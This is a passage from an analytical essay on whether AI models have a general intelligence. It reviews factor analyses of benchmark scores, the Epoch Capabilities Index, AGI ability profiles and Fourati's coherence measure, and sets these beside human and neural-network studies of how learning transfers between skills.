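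He also removed the first component and examined the remaining correlations among the five tests. Competition mathematics still correlated with graduate science (0.59), and school arithmetic with programming (0.53), but seven of the ten correlations were negative. He concludes that models now partly trade off one ability against others. He compares each model to a hedgehog that knows one big thing, with a group of foxes inside that know many things.

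But most of this apparent trade-off comes from arithmetic. The five tests have nearly equal weights in the first component, so removing it is much like subtracting each model's own average from its scores. A model that is above its average on one test must be below it on another. With five tests, this alone produces an average correlation of −1/(5 − 1) = −0.25, and Krakauer found −0.24. The two positive pairs, however, suggest that models have something like the broad abilities that psychologists find in people.

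Much of Krakauer's discussion is about tools. Models now run code and search the web, but these benchmarks were designed to test them without tools. He compares this to measuring a literate person's intelligence while forbidding them to write anything down. He thinks intelligence belongs to the whole system of individual and tools, and that researchers should focus less on AGI and more on the many dimensions of reasoning in people, animals and machines.

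This is a reasonable complaint about the benchmarks, and it doesn't depend on the figures for each period. His claim that tools have already changed what the general factor measures has much less support, because it rests largely on a 6.4-degree shift in the factor's direction when a single model, DeepSeek V3, was added to the data.

### Larger tables and unusual tests

In *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*, Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh (2026) analysed 156 models, a larger sample that avoids the worst of the problems with sample size. They used scores on ten widely used benchmarks from the testing company Artificial Analysis. One factor was enough, and it accounted for 75% of the variance. They regard this partly as a fault in the benchmarks, many of which seem to measure the same thing.

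They therefore gave ten models three tests that neuropsychologists use on people. One was a picture puzzle in which the test-taker works out the missing figure in a three-by-three grid. The models' average over the three tests correlated at 0.86 with their average on standard benchmarks, but the picture puzzle correlated at only 0.09. This hints that the general factor would be weaker if benchmarks were more varied, but only weakly, because with ten models the puzzle's true correlation could be anywhere from about −0.6 to 0.7.

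Narrower sets of tests tend to give higher figures. In *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (2026), the first component accounted for 95% of the variance in ten models' scores on 23 tasks. But all the tasks were about cybersecurity, so the result provides little evidence about whether a model that is good at finding software flaws is also good at history.

The main evidence against a single general ability comes from *JE-IRT* (2025), which represents each model as a point in a space with many dimensions. The models did not lie along one line, and their differences were spread fairly evenly over the dimensions. However, the number of dimensions that mattered grew with the number the method allowed, so the result partly reflects how many the researchers chose to allow. The method also comes from a tradition that analyses answers to individual questions, while a benchmark score averages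 over all the questions and hides many of the differences between models.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks progress in AI, publishes a single number for each model's general capability. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, explain the method. They wanted to compare models that had never taken the same tests, such as an old model that would score zero on today's hardest benchmark and a new one that would get nearly everything right on an old benchmark. They assume that

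score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

where C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is how steeply scores on that benchmark rise with capability. A model whose capability equals the difficulty scores 50%. Ho and colleagues put GPT-4 at 1.60 and GPT-5 at 2.65. On a benchmark with a difficulty of 2 and a slope of 2, GPT-4 should therefore score 31% and GPT-5 79%.

A computer finds the values of C, D and α that best fit the 1,324 known scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. The public version of the index stretches the scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150.

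The index assumes that models have a general capability, so the index itself isn't evidence for one. Ho and colleagues say that a single number cannot really capture what a model can do. The evidence for a general capability is how well the formula fits the scores. On benchmarks with more than 40 scores, it explained 81% of the variance on average. Its errors also had a pattern. Claude models did better than predicted on a software engineering benchmark and worse on one that involves images, while some Gemini models did the reverse.

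Epoch AI has also published simple correlations between benchmarks, with a median of 0.73. Tests of the same kind, such as two mathematics benchmarks, correlated only slightly more than tests of different kinds. The two medians are 0.79 and 0.68, although Epoch AI's page is inconsistent about which median belongs to which group.

The most interesting of these analyses is Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, published shortly after the release of Gemini 3. It covers only benchmarks from 2023 onwards and models with at least eight scores. Every benchmark counted positively towards the first component, which accounted for about half of the variance. This is far less than Krakauer's 90%, probably because the benchmarks were more varied and the models were released closer together.

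The second component was only just larger than chance would produce. Models scored high on it if they were good at long computer tasks and relatively bad at vision and advanced mathematics. The author named it "Claudiness" after a colleague recognized the pattern as Claude's, since the five highest-scoring models were all Anthropic's and the five lowest were all OpenAI's.

Epoch AI now calculates separate indices for mathematics and software engineering. According to its *Domain-specific ECI*, a model with a mathematics index of 160 does as well at mathematics as a typical model with a general index of 160, even if its own general index is 155. Epoch AI's *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* (2026) reports that in May 2026, Claude models were still better at software engineering than typical models with the same general index. The gap in mathematics may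 be closing, since the mathematics indices of Opus 4.6 and 4.7 were within a point of their general indices.

A single number summarizes the scores much less well when the table includes people. Most people do nearly perfectly on certain abstract puzzles and little better than chance on graduate-level science questions, while many models do the opposite. *A four axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* (General-Purpose AI Policy Lab, 2026) therefore estimates four abilities for each test-taker: fluid intelligence, scientific knowledge and reasoning, agentic capabilities (carrying out long tasks), and answering the kinds of question found in older benchmarks. When the Lab predicted scores it had left out of the calculation, using four abilities was much more accurate than using one.

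This is good evidence that a single index leaves something out, but not that there are exactly four abilities. Only 6% of the table was filled in, and the calculation didn't settle on one set of abilities until the Lab added assumptions, for example that each new model in a family is probably better than the last. Even then, four of the ten runs put the human groups in different places.

### Deep and contingent worlds

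The author who found Claudiness offers two possible reasons why one dimension captures so much of the variation in test scores. In a "deep" world, a single underlying ability governs how well models do at tasks that look unrelated. Developers can only improve that one ability, which makes the model better at everything. In a "contingent" world, models have many separate abilities, and improving each one takes unrelated work. Developers do all of this work anyway because customers want models that can do many things.

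AlphaGo was superhuman at Go and could do nothing else, as one would expect in a contingent world. Early large language models looked more like evidence for a deep world, because training on ordinary web text made them better than specialised programs at one language task after another.

Benchmark scores look much the same whether or not a model's abilities contribute to one another. Suppose a developer's spending accounts for three quarters of the variance in every score, and separate work on each ability accounts for the rest. Every pair of benchmarks will then correlate at 0.75, close to Epoch AI's median of 0.73, even though no ability contributes to any other.

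The author thinks Claudiness is slight evidence for the contingent world. Anthropic concentrated on programming and long computer tasks, which did not make its models exceptional at advanced mathematics. Developers also spend heavily on training material for particular industries, which they might not need to do if one ability determined performance on every task. But that training could also help with other tasks.

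The proposed test is to find an unusual benchmark that models have not trained on and see whether scores on it follow the general dimension. This is hard because outsiders don't know what the models saw in training, so they can't tell which benchmarks are unusual. Benchmarks on which the best models fail also get more attention than those on which they do as well as expected.

Whether the correlations between test scores are contingent matters for predictions about AI. If they are, models can keep improving at almost everything, but developers have to pay for each improvement separately, and progress slows if the money runs out.

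Neither world fits the integration view very well. If there is only one ability, there is nothing to integrate, and if improving each ability takes unrelated work, learning one doesn't help with another. It seems more likely that some skills transfer and others don't. For example, learning to program might help a model with logic puzzles but not with reading an X-ray. This would also fit the correlations. To choose between these possibilities, researchers would need to train a model on one skill and test it on another.

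### Release date, size and shared data

Release date, model size, shared training data, and developers who work on every benchmark at once could each make scores correlate across models, even if the abilities inside each model were unrelated.

Release date is the most obvious possible cause of these correlations. A model from 2025 beats one from 2019 on almost any test, so a table that includes both will have high correlations. Krakauer tried to remove this effect by fitting a straight line through each benchmark's scores over time and keeping only how far each model was above or below the line. Date alone explained between 47% and 72% of the variance in each of the five tests. With its effect removed, the first component's share of the variance fell from 90% to 77%, and the average correlation was still 0.71. Improvement over time therefore inflates the general factor but does not seem to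 explain all of it.

Kearns controlled for model size, using 4,395 models and 19 tasks from the BIG-Bench Hard benchmark. Subtracting the score predicted from each model's number of parameters lowered the average correlation between tasks from 0.64 to 0.48. With 19 tasks, this reduces the first component's share of the variance from about 66% to about 51%, which is in the usual range for people.

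Kearns goes further and concludes that Ilić and Gignac's general factor is best explained as a stand-in for model size. The evidence for this is weaker than it looks, because including size in the analysis made almost no difference. A standard analysis of the 19 tasks gave one dominant factor, with 72% of the variance that the tasks share. Kearns's preferred analysis, which includes size and assumes an S-shaped relation between ability and score, gave three substantial factors, with 41%, 36% and 14%. But an analysis with the S-shaped relation and without size gave 41%, 37% and 14%, so the dominant factor split because of the S-shaped relation.

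The fall from 0.64 to 0.48 is more convincing, and it may understate the effect of scale. Kearns's correction treats two models with the same number of parameters as equal, even if one trained on much more text.

Whether size should count as a confound is also debatable. If larger networks are better at everything, then size is one cause of the general factor, much like the single cause that Spearman's followers looked for in people. But this would not show that a model's abilities help one another.

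None of these studies separates out the effect of shared training data. Removing near-copies of models, as Ilić and Gignac did, does not help much, because even unrelated models learn from many of the same web pages. If a developer collects more and cleaner text, the model may improve at law, medicine and programming together because the text covers all three.

These analyses also don't control for developers who aim at every benchmark at once. Epoch AI warns that its index probably overrates some models because their developers optimise for particular benchmarks. It sees some evidence that developers of open-weight models, which anyone can download, do this more aggressively. A developer that trains separately for twenty benchmarks will do well on all twenty, which will make the general factor look stronger.

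### What the correlations can say about one model

Because test scores are correlated across models, someone who knows a model's scores on a few benchmarks can make a good guess about its score on another of the same general sort. The correlations also suggest that current models don't usually trade one ability for another, since models that are better at mathematics are mostly better at programming and history too.

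Correlations between AI models' test scores provide much less evidence about integration. If some phones had faster processors than others, the speeds of their apps would correlate across phones, producing a general factor even if the apps were unconnected. AI models' test scores could produce a general factor in the same way, even if no model's abilities worked together.

For the same reason, a general factor can't show whether a particular model is generally intelligent. Gignac and Eva Szodorai have proposed using "artificial general intelligence" to mean the pattern of positive correlations itself, which would make it present at every level of ability. But half of the 591 models solved fewer than 9% of the school word problems. These models contribute to the general factor as much as the strong ones do, yet few people would call them generally intelligent.

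Only the Policy Lab's analysis came near the question of how abilities combine. The main version of its formula adds skills together, so a test-taker's strong skill can make up for a weak one. The Lab also tried a version in which a benchmark requires all its skills at once, so that one weak skill is enough to ruin the score, as in process overlap theory. There were too few scores for that calculation to converge. An intermediate version did converge under heavy restrictions, but it made worse predictions than simple addition.

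## Measuring a model ability by ability

Correlations between benchmarks describe a group of models. To describe a single model, researchers can list the abilities that people have, test the model on each one and report the results as an ability profile. A profile shows weaknesses that a total score would hide, but it reveals much less about whether the abilities work together.

### "A Definition of AGI"

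*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) contains the best-known list of abilities. The paper defines AGI as an AI whose mental abilities are at least as broad and as strong as those of a well-educated adult. Its list has ten broad abilities, adapted from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll model of human intelligence, and each is worth 10% of the total score.

| Domain | Example of a task | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
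| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| General knowledge | predict what a glass bottle does when it hits concrete | 8% | 9% |
| Reading and writing | find a battery's warranty period in a document | 6% | 10% |
| Mathematics | solve a calculus problem | 4% | 10% |
| On-the-spot reasoning | plan a trip to three cities around the available flights | 0% | 7% |
| Working memory | add a number to a list, then reverse the list | 2% | 4% |
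| Long-term memory storage | recall a shopping list from an earlier conversation | 0% | 0% |
| Long-term memory retrieval | think of many uses for a pencil; avoid inventing facts | 4% | 4% |
| Visual processing | recognise a shape after someone has rotated it | 0% | 4% |
| Auditory processing | tell which of two notes is higher | 0% | 6% |
| Speed | copy out a passage against the clock | 3% | 3% |
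| Total | | 27% | 57% |

Each domain consists of narrower tests. On-the-spot reasoning, for example, has 2 points for deduction, 4 for induction (working out a rule from examples), 2 for understanding what other people know, 1 for planning and 1 for adaptation. The adaptation test is a card game in which the player is told whether each choice was right and has to discover the secret sorting rule. GPT-5 got half the points for induction, none for adaptation and full marks for the rest.

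Hendrycks and colleagues describe the tasks instead of supplying a fixed set of questions, so anyone can grade a new system with the best tests available at the time. This makes it harder for a developer to train a model on the answers, but two graders may reach different totals. Another advantage, according to *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), is that psychologists had already settled the domains, so nobody can declare a system general by picking the domains that suit it. But the paper points out that breadth here means covering the domains, and does not require a system to cope with new conditions.

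The weights are harder to defend. Planning is worth 1 point, the same as drawing circles quickly with a mouse. Hendrycks and colleagues accept that other weights could be reasonable, and the choice changes the score considerably. GPT-5 would score 63% if the total left out memory storage, but 44% if storage counted for 30% and the other nine domains shared the rest equally.

### Capability contortions

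GPT-5 scored zero for memory storage because it could not keep what it learned. The tests include summarising the end of a novel the user shared yesterday and formatting a balance sheet to a standard the user explained earlier in the week. Developers stop adjusting a model's network when training ends, so without outside help each conversation starts from the same state.

Users often don't notice this because a model can use one ability to make up for another, which Hendrycks and colleagues call a "capability contortion". Their main example is the context window, the text a model can take in at once. A programmer can put an entire codebase into it, and the model will seem to remember the project. But this takes a lot of computation, and it stops working when the job takes weeks and the history no longer fits. Their other example is web search, which makes up for a model's tendency to invent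 facts when its recall fails.

Burnell and colleagues would presumably be more lenient, because their Google DeepMind framework tests a whole system, including its tools. But they recognise that if a system can look up a historical event, a test of its memory for history becomes a test of its searching. They require at least that the people in the comparison group get the same tools.

Whether a contortion should count against a system depends on the purpose of the test. An employer doesn't much care whether an assistant remembers a client's address or looks it up. But notes preserve facts better than they preserve skills. A human assistant who has dealt with fifty difficult clients will probably handle the next one better, but a file describing those fifty conversations may not help a model nearly as much. According to *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent*, a September 2026 post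 by the consultancy Forrester, GPT-6 Astra, aided by software that improved its memory, learned while it played unfamiliar games, but the learning "dies with the run".

### Where GPT-5 lost its other points

Adam Khoja, a co-author of the definition, examined GPT-5's gaps with the writer Laura Hiscott in *AGI's Last Bottlenecks* (2025). They called the model "roughly halfway" to AGI and argued that most of what it lacked required only ordinary engineering. On a test of spatial reasoning, for instance, GPT-5 scored 70.8%, compared with 43.8% for GPT-4o a year earlier and 88.9% for people. They thought memory storage would need a breakthrough, though one no larger than the invention of models that reason before answering. Khoja gave a 50% chance that a publicly released model would score above 95% under the definition by the end of 2028, and an 80% chance by the end of 2030.

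"Halfway" is misleading if some points are much harder to gain than others, and Khoja and Hiscott's account implies that they are. The ten points GPT-5 lacked for storage could take longer to gain than the six it lacked for visual processing.

Khoja and Hiscott's most interesting evidence comes from puzzles that models get wrong for reasons unrelated to logic. On a well-known picture test of reasoning, the best models scored 15 to 40 points higher when they received a written description of each puzzle. When an engineer enlarged other puzzles without changing their logic, models did much worse. Khoja and Hiscott conclude that the models could reason well enough but had trouble perceiving the puzzles.

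### Profiles of later models

The 57% is the score of a leading model from August 2025. In August 2026, the website for the Center for AI Safety's *A Definition of AGI* still showed scores only for GPT-4 and GPT-5.

The nearest substitute is a Google study, *Uneven Evolution of Cognition Across Generations of Generative AI Models* (Galatzer-Levy, McDuff and colleagues, 2026), which covers models up to Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4. The study first tested six models from 2024 or earlier on most of a standard human IQ test. The models usually scored around the 98th percentile or higher for verbal comprehension and working memory. In perceptual reasoning, which covers tasks such as completing a pattern or spotting what is missing from a picture, five of the six scored below the 1st percentile, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored at the 10th.

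Because many of these scores were close to the top or bottom of the scale, the group wrote a new test with 428 questions and a far wider range of difficulty. People taking the human test repeat or rearrange at most nine digits, while the new test uses sequences of up to 1,600 items. The odds of a correct answer were more than fifty times higher for Gemini 3.1 Pro than for Gemini 1.5 Flash. If Gemini 1.5 Flash had a 50% chance of answering a question correctly, Gemini 3.1 Pro had a chance of about 98%.

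Two of the tests used the same algebra. Each question presented some balanced scales with different shapes on them, and the model had to work out which shapes would balance another scale. Successive models soon came close to full marks when the question described the scales in words, but improved much more slowly when it showed them in a picture. They improved least at noticing what an editor had removed from an image.

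Galatzer-Levy and colleagues suspect that the models' design limits them, but they also mention a shortage of visual training material, and their results fit both explanations. The results also leave open whether the models fail at integration. A model may fail the picture version because it misidentifies the shapes, or it may identify them correctly but fail to apply its algebra to them, which would be a failure to combine two abilities it has. A tester could distinguish these cases by asking the model to describe the picture before solving the problem.

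Burnell and colleagues plan a more thorough assessment. They would test a system on private questions for each of their ten faculties, give the same questions to a representative sample of adults who have finished secondary school, and report the percentage of people the system beats on each faculty. So far they have plotted results only for imaginary systems, because many of the faculties lack good tests. In March 2026 they announced a contest, with $200,000 in prizes, for tests of the five faculties with the largest gaps: learning, attention, social cognition, executive functions (planning and self-control), and knowledge of one's own thinking.

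One of their proposed milestones is a system that beats the median person on all ten faculties. They describe this as matching at least half the sample, but it is a much higher standard than being average. If the faculties were unrelated, only one person in 1,024 would be above the median on all ten. Even if every pair of faculties correlated at 0.5, only about one person in eleven would be.

### Do human categories fit a language model?

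Reddy (2025) argues in *The Catastrophic Paradox of Human Cognitive Frameworks in Large Language Model Evaluation* that tests based on the Cattell-Horn-Carroll model cannot meaningfully measure a language model, because its memory and attention work so differently from a person's. As evidence, he scored models' answers both by whether they exactly matched the expected wording and by whether another AI judged them correct. Across 1,800 answers, the two scores correlated at only 0.175. On knowledge questions, every model got 100% for exact matches but only 25% to 62% from the judge.

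This evidence is very weak. An answer that matches the expected wording exactly must contain the right idea, so a low mark from the judge suggests a fault in the marking. Reddy illustrates the pattern with a model that answers a question about the capital of France in a full sentence, scoring 0 for exact match but getting full marks from the judge. His table shows the reverse. In his abstract, he also reports exact-match accuracy on knowledge questions as close to zero in one sentence and 100% in the next.

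The study also covers only four abilities, and its list of nine models includes one twice. More than half of GPT-4's answers were invalid, which probably explains its score of zero for reading and writing. The judge rated Claude 3 Opus above Gemini 2.5 Flash on all four abilities, yet Reddy's formula gives Claude an IQ of 85 and Gemini an IQ of 121. His results mostly show that something went wrong with the scoring, though he may be right about human categories.

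Da Pelo, Donvito and colleagues (2026) make a better argument in *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS*. They use the term "ascription fallacy" for concluding that a machine works the way people do because it gets human-level results. Their main target is Centaur, a language model further trained on more than ten million decisions by volunteers in psychology experiments. Centaur predicts people's choices so well that its developers proposed it as a candidate for a unified theory of the mind. Da Pelo and colleagues found that other language models predicted choices in one of the experiments about as well when given only information about how the task worked.

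Burnell and colleagues avoid the fallacy because they claim to measure only what a system accomplishes, not how it does so. But a correct score can then predict less about a model than about a person. In people, a working memory test predicts performance on many other tasks that depend on the same limited memory. A model that can reverse a list of a thousand digits may use a method that doesn't help it follow a complicated set of instructions.

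The list of abilities may also be incomplete. Psychologists built the Cattell-Horn-Carroll model from differences between people, so it may leave out an ability that nearly all adults have to the same degree. This justifies adding tests and checking whether each score predicts anything else about a model, but it doesn't justify abandoning profiles, since GPT-5's inability to remember yesterday's conversation was a real weakness whatever we call it.

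### Fourati's penalty for gaps

Hendrycks and colleagues warn that their total score "could be misleading". A system that scored 90% overall but 0% for memory storage would have a kind of amnesia, so they recommend publishing the score for each ability along with the total. Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, proposes changing how the total is calculated instead. An average lets a high score in mathematics offset a zero for memory, but he argues that excellent mathematics cannot make up for a missing memory in a real mind.

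He replaces the average with a family of generalised means,

Mₚ = ((s₁ᵖ + s₂ᵖ + … + s₁₀ᵖ) / 10)^(1/p)

where s₁ to s₁₀ are the domain scores and p sets how far a strength can offset a weakness. With p = 1 this is the ordinary average. As p approaches 0 it becomes the geometric mean, which for ten scores means multiplying them together and taking the tenth root. With p = −1 it is the harmonic mean, which is stricter still. For a system with just two abilities, at 100% and 25%, the three means are 62.5%, 50% and 40%. Fourati's final measure is the average of Mₚ over all values of p from −1 to 1. On this measure GPT-5 falls from 58% to 24%, and GPT-4 from 27% to 7%.

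(His starting figure for GPT-5 is 58% instead of 57%, apparently because he uses 50% for working memory where the published table has 40%.)

The geometric mean is easy to check by hand. GPT-5's nine scores above zero multiply to

0.9 × 1 × 1 × 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.4 × 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.00907

The tenth score, for memory storage, is zero, and a single zero makes the whole product, and therefore the overall score, zero. To prevent this, Fourati replaces the zero with 0.000001. The product is then 0.00000000907, and its tenth root is 0.157, or about 16%.

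He could have substituted another number, and the result depends heavily on which one:

| Number substituted for zero | Geometric mean for GPT-5 |
| --- | --- |
| 1% | 39% |
| 0.1% | 31% |
| 0.01% | 25% |
| one in a million | 16% |
| one in a hundred million | 10% |

Each time the substitute becomes ten times smaller, the result drops by about a fifth. Fourati's formula takes scores out of 100, so a substitute of 0.000001 is one hundred-millionth of the maximum score and would give the 10% in the last row. His published 16% requires scores from 0 to 1. His final measure is a little less sensitive to the substitute, but a substitute of 1% would still raise it from 24% to about 36%.

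Fourati suggests thinking of the substitute as the smallest competence a test can detect. That would be a sensible way to choose it, but a test with a hundred questions can barely detect a success rate of 1%, let alone one in a million. By his reasoning, the higher figures in the table are easier to justify than the one he published.

Fourati also recalculates GPT-5's results with its memory storage score raised from 0% to 30% and its other scores unchanged. The average rises only from 58% to 61%, while the geometric mean rises from 16% to 55%, so most of the penalty comes from a single zero. When he applies his measure to 17 benchmarks on which no model scored zero, Gemini 3 Pro gets 67%, close to its plain average of 72%.

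In support of the measure, Fourati notes that two versions of GPT-5 scored 18% and 10% on a set of hard visual puzzles, which is closer to the measure's 24% than to the average of 58%. GPT-4's 7% on the measure is likewise close to its 6% on a different benchmark. These matches are weak evidence because benchmarks differ in difficulty, and an easier set of puzzles would have seemed to support the average instead.

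His basic objection is still good. Nobody can make up for amnesia by being better at calculus, yet a plain average lets skill at calculus offset poor memory. But the profile already shows the zero score without an arbitrary constant.

### Balance without integration

Fourati's formula uses ten numbers and no information about how the abilities behind them are connected. It therefore does not measure coherence or integration in the sense of abilities working together, although he describes it as a measure of "coherence" and says that it separates breadth of performance from "integration of capability".

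A phone could have ten apps, each as good as a well-educated adult in one of the ten domains, with no way to pass information between them. It would score 100% in every domain, so its generalised mean would be 100% for any value of p. Its scores would be perfectly balanced, but it still couldn't adapt the almond cake for a guest with a nut allergy, because the app that picks the flour couldn't get information about the allergy from the app that stores it.

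The geometric mean can exaggerate the effect of a gap. A deaf professor with full marks in nine domains and none in auditory processing would have an average of 90%, but a geometric mean of 25% with Fourati's substitute for zero. Few people would think she had lost three quarters of her general intelligence. Someone with full marks in everything except memory storage would get the same scores, but would be unable to do most jobs. The geometric mean treats all ten domains as equally necessary, and neither it nor the average shows which gaps would stop the other abilities from being useful.

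Hendrycks and colleagues write that complex tasks rarely use one domain alone, and that some of their tests deliberately use several. Following a film, for instance, takes hearing, vision and working memory. The ten apps could therefore reach 100% only if each had its own copy of whatever it needed from the others. But the film test counts towards the working memory score, so a low mark doesn't show whether the system saw badly, heard badly or failed to combine what it saw and heard.

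*GIM* (Patel, Rezende and McClain, 2026), a benchmark of 820 problems from Meta, is a more direct attempt to test abilities together. Experts were asked to write problems that need only widely available knowledge but several kinds of thinking at once. In one, a historian has a letter dated October 1955 and asks which building hosted the meeting it mentions. The letterhead includes a ZIP code, which the United States did not introduce until 1963, so the letter is probably a fake and the meeting may never have happened. The model has to read the letter, recall without being asked when ZIP codes were introduced, and take that into account in its answer.

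Among 22 models, those that did well on one category of these problems mostly did well on the others. Patel and colleagues take this as a sign that each problem draws on many abilities at once. But scores on ordinary benchmarks are also positively correlated, so we would expect much the same result anyway. The benchmark also doesn't separately score the skills each problem requires, so a model that is fooled by the letter may simply not know when ZIP codes began.

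## Experiments on transfer from one skill to another

The most direct way to find out whether one ability helps another is to train a learner on one task and look for improvement on a different one. Psychologists have done this with people for more than a century, and AI researchers now do it with language models. The experiment needs a control, a similar learner who takes the same tests without the training, because people often do better the second time they take a test.

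### Guessing the size of rectangles

In 1901 the American psychologists Edward Thorndike and Robert Woodworth had volunteers guess the areas of rectangles and told them the true area after each guess. After one or two thousand guesses the volunteers were much better at it. But they improved less at judging other shapes of similar size, and some did not improve at all.

Even their skill with rectangles varied from one size to the next. One volunteer's typical error was 6.2 square centimetres for areas of 41 square centimetres, but only 3.1 for areas of 42. With ten guesses at each size, that gap could be due to chance, but such jumps were too common across the experiment for chance to explain them all.

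Thorndike and Woodworth concluded that practice probably carries over only where two tasks share "identical elements". For example, someone might judge a triangle's area by picturing a rectangle that looks about as big. One volunteer noticed that their guesses tended to be too low and made a habit of correcting for it, which works for any shape. That volunteer was the only one who did not improve more on familiar shapes than on unfamiliar ones.

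The experiment measured how well people judged new shapes, not how quickly they could learn to judge them. Thorndike and Woodworth pointed out that practice might speed up later learning even when it brings no immediate improvement.

### Chess, music and memory exercises

Psychologists now distinguish near transfer, such as studying algebra and getting better at geometry, from far transfer, such as studying algebra and getting better at Chinese. Gobet and Sala (2022), in *Cognitive Training*, combined the results of many experiments that tested for far transfer from chess, music, video games and working-memory exercises. The table gives the average gain on tests of distant skills, in standard deviations.

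| Training | All control groups | Active control groups only, corrected for publication bias |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Working memory, children | 0.13 | 0.01 |
| Working memory, adults | 0.12 | 0.00 |
| Action video games, adults | 0.08 | −0.01 |
| Music, children | 0.19 | −0.02 |
| Chess, children | 0.13 | 0.01 |

An active control group does some other engaging activity, so its members also expect to improve. A passive one carries on as usual. Across studies with either kind of control, the average effect is 0.12 standard deviations, enough to move an average person from the 50th percentile to about the 55th. Counting only studies with active controls and correcting for journals' preference for positive results reduces the effect to 0.00. The figure for chess is the least certain because it rests on only three samples.

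Some newer results look more favorable to transfer. *Effects of music training on executive functions in preschool children* reports a gain of 0.35 in working memory. But the size of such a gain depends a lot on what the comparison group was doing. *Musical Instrument Practice as Sensorimotor and Motor–Cognitive Skill Training in Healthy Aging* reports that studies of older adults tend to find smaller effects when the control group also does an activity, and that one trial found piano lessons no better than listening to music.

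Longer music training does not seem to produce transfer either. Morfoisse, Becuwe and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of Education and Music Training on the Development of Abstract Thinking*, tested 528 children in poor suburbs of Paris, about half of whom attended schools with compulsory violin lessons for up to four years. The violinists were no better than the other children at spotting patterns in rows of animals, picking out the odd shape, or noticing a wrong note in an eight-note tune, even though the last task is close to violin practice. The schools had volunteered for the lessons, so the study was not a randomised experiment.

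*Examining Working Memory Training for Healthy Adults* confirms that working-memory exercises produce a small gain on other tests of working memory, which is an example of near transfer. But a few months' practice at one thing does very little to improve people's abilities in general, so people would have very little intelligence if it consisted in such broad improvement.

These results are less damaging to mutualism, the theory that abilities help one another grow. In the version described earlier, each of ten abilities adds 7% of its level to every other. A lasting gain in one then raises each of the others by only about a sixth as much, and only after they have had time to grow. If exercises improved working memory by 0.3 standard deviations, each other ability would gain about 0.05, which most experiments are too small and too short to detect.

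### Years of schooling

Defenders of transfer can reply that a few weeks of exercises are a poor substitute for a childhood of learning. *How much does education improve intelligence?* (Ritchie and Tucker-Drob, 2018), a meta-analysis covering more than 600,000 people, found that each extra year of education raised test scores by roughly 1 to 5 IQ points. One of the studies used a reform in Norway that added two years of compulsory schooling at different times in different places. Men who had to stay in school longer gained about 3.7 points for each extra year.

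The gains vary with the stage of education and the design of the study: 5.23 points for starting school a year earlier, 2.06 for a year of extra compulsory schooling and 1.20 for a year of higher education. *A formal model accounting for measurement reliability shows attenuated effect* argues that the 1.20 figure is unreliable because the studies behind it compare people by an earlier test score, an imperfect measure of their earlier ability.

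*Schooling substantially improves intelligence* (Judd, Sauce and Klingberg, 2022) compared children of almost the same age who had spent different amounts of time in school. It found that more schooling improved working memory and reasoning about unfamiliar problems, as well as vocabulary and arithmetic. Schools teach vocabulary and arithmetic directly, so those gains are not transfer.

It is less clear that schooling improves one general capacity. Ritchie, Bates and Deary (2015), in *Is Education Associated With Improvements in General Cognitive Ability*, gave ten tests to 1,091 Scots aged about 70, most of whom had taken an intelligence test at 11. The statistical model that fitted best linked education directly to seven of the ten tests, and not to the general factor behind them. School may therefore teach many separate skills, each of which transfers only to similar tasks.

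Language is the best candidate for a skill that transfers widely, since someone who can read can learn almost anything from a book. Gilbert and Kim (2026), in *Mapping the Mechanisms of Interdisciplinary Learning Transfer from Reading to Math Achievement*, analysed a reading programme that researchers had randomly assigned to some of 30 American schools. Children who followed it for three years scored 0.13 standard deviations higher in reading than children who followed it for one. A year later they scored 0.14 standard deviations higher in mathematics, although the programme taught none. About half of the mathematics gain seems to have come through better reading.

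This is one of the few solid cases of learning that crosses subjects, but the mathematics tests consisted mostly of word problems. One question for ten-year-olds, about a cafeteria manager's order of 1,251 cartons of milk, required the reading level of a child of about fourteen. Thorndike and Woodworth would have called the reading an identical element. The control schools also continued their usual lessons, so they were a passive control.

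Skills sometimes transfer little even within a subject. *Children's arithmetic skills do not transfer between applied and academic mathematics* (Banerjee, Bhattacharjee et al., 2025) compared Indian children who work in markets with children who only go to school. More than a third of the working children solved a market problem that only 1% of the schoolchildren got right, but the schoolchildren were more accurate at simple abstract sums.

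A weaker version of the integration view is consistent with these results. People may be able to carry a skill from one subject to a distant one by learning many things in between, even though they do not carry it there directly.

### Forgetting and negative transfer in neural networks

When a neural network learns a new task, it can lose the ability to do an old one. Researchers call this catastrophic forgetting, and people mostly don't have this problem. In 1989 the psychologists Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen taught a small network to add one to a digit and then taught it to add two, and it soon forgot how to add one.

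A network with two adjustable numbers, w₁ and w₂, shows why. Its answer to the inputs x₁ and x₂ is w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, and w₁ and w₂ both start at 0.

- In task A both inputs are 1 and the correct answer is 10. Training raises the two numbers equally, to 5 each.
- In task B the inputs are 1 and 0 and the correct answer is 8. The network answers 5. That is wrong, but closer than the 0 it would have given without task A, so task A has transferred to task B.
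- Training on task B raises w₁ to 8 and leaves w₂ at 5. The network now answers 13 on task A, which it used to get right.

The network could solve both tasks with the values 8 and 2, and it would learn those values if the trainer mixed the tasks. It forgets task A because nothing in the training for task B preserves what it learned.

If the correct answer to task B had been −8, learning task A would have moved the network further from it, which is called negative transfer. This often happens because a model learns a habit that works on one task and fails on another, according to *Gym-V (2026)*, which trained models on visual puzzles and games. Practice at FrozenLake, a game about crossing ice without falling into holes, made a model worse at 2048, a game about sliding numbered tiles.

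### Gato and the RT-X robots

*A Generalist Agent (2022)* introduced Gato, a single network that DeepMind trained on hundreds of tasks. Gato could play Atari games, caption pictures, stack blocks with a robot arm and hold a conversation, though rather poorly. But a network of the same design and size trained only on Atari beat the average human at 44 games, while Gato did so at 23. Training on the other tasks seems to have used capacity that Gato needed for Atari.

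DeepMind also tested whether this training helped with tasks it had deliberately left out. It gave smaller versions of Gato a few demonstrations of each new task and compared them with a network that had no earlier training.

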